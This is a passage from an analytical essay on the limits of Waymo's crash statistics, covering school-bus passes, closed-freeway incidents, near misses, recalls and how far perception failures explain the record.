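None of the closed-freeway incidents from the autumn and none of the 12 cited school-bus passes led to a collision, so they don't count towards Waymo's crash rate. That is correct for a count of crashes, but the lack of collisions is weak evidence of how dangerous the behaviour was. Twelve passes without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about 22 percent per pass. Even at an appalling rate of one collision per 100 passes, 12 passes would usually end without one.

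Near misses are the largest gap in the record, because no national database collects them. According to a letter from Austin's school district, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district could count the violations because its buses carry cameras, and a district without them might never have noticed the pattern.

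Crash counts also omit harm that a car causes by blocking traffic, as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it would also leave out a collision between two other cars that swerved because a Waymo car stopped suddenly. The human benchmark has the same gap, since police records don't count untouched vehicles as part of a crash, but nobody knows whether the two gaps are equally large.

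### Whether edge cases dominate the harm

Edge cases do not dominate the injuries in the record. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and the IIHS study found that Waymo's car is seldom the striking vehicle. The greatest reductions are in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, where a driver who always pays attention and never drinks has an obvious advantage. Ordinary human error caused so much of the harm from human-driven cars that removing it prevented more harm than the edge cases added.

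Most recalls and service pauses concern edge cases, if the term includes situations that are common on the road but poorly covered in development, such as those involving school buses or traffic cones. The first wave of school-bus violations is a doubtful case, because the cars had handled those buses until an update introduced a conflict between two goals. Calling that an edge case would stretch the term to cover almost any failure.

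The failures also vary in how far perception was to blame:

| Situation | What the car detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus | Decided it was in the way and drove on |
| School bus in Atlanta | Not the lights or stop sign, according to Waymo | Drove round the bus |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Not the closure signs | Drove into the work zone |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area | Possibly not the work zone | Drove between the cones |
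| Flooded road | The water | Slowed but did not stop |
| Officer directing traffic | The officer, until something blocked the view | Did not stay stopped |

Only the Atlanta and Phoenix cases are clearly detection failures. In the flood and the first wave of school-bus violations, the car detected the important object but then made the wrong inference or reacted too weakly. A better object detector would have fixed few of these problems. The thesis fits the record better as a claim about the whole driving system than about perception alone.

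Recalls are also a selective sample of faults. A repeated error that a school district films or a highway patrol reports is much more likely to lead to a recall than scattered errors that engineers quietly fix. Unusual situations may therefore make up a smaller share of Waymo's faults than of its recalls.

Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so much lower than human drivers' if its cars could not handle the difficult situations that people meet. It presents recalls as part of a healthy process in which the company finds a fault, restricts the cars if necessary, and fixes the whole fleet. The crash data support the first claim well for city streets but can't support it for freeways, because the comparison leaves them out.

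Critics point out that violations continued after each remedy Waymo announced, first for school buses and then for closed freeways. California's regulator considered repeated entries into places where people were working reason enough to act before anyone got hurt. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, add that a fleet with a lower crash rate than humans is not necessarily "safe", since the average driver is a low standard. Waymo partly agrees, writing that its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it leaves to its safety case.

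Both readings fit the data because each restriction removes part of the evidence. When Waymo takes its cars off freeways after 11 incidents without a collision, nobody learns whether a later incident would have killed a road worker. The low injury count shows that the cars, their human helpers and these withdrawals have together kept the harm small so far, but the situations themselves may still be dangerous. It would be a mistake to use the count as a reason to send the cars back before they can recognise a closed lane.
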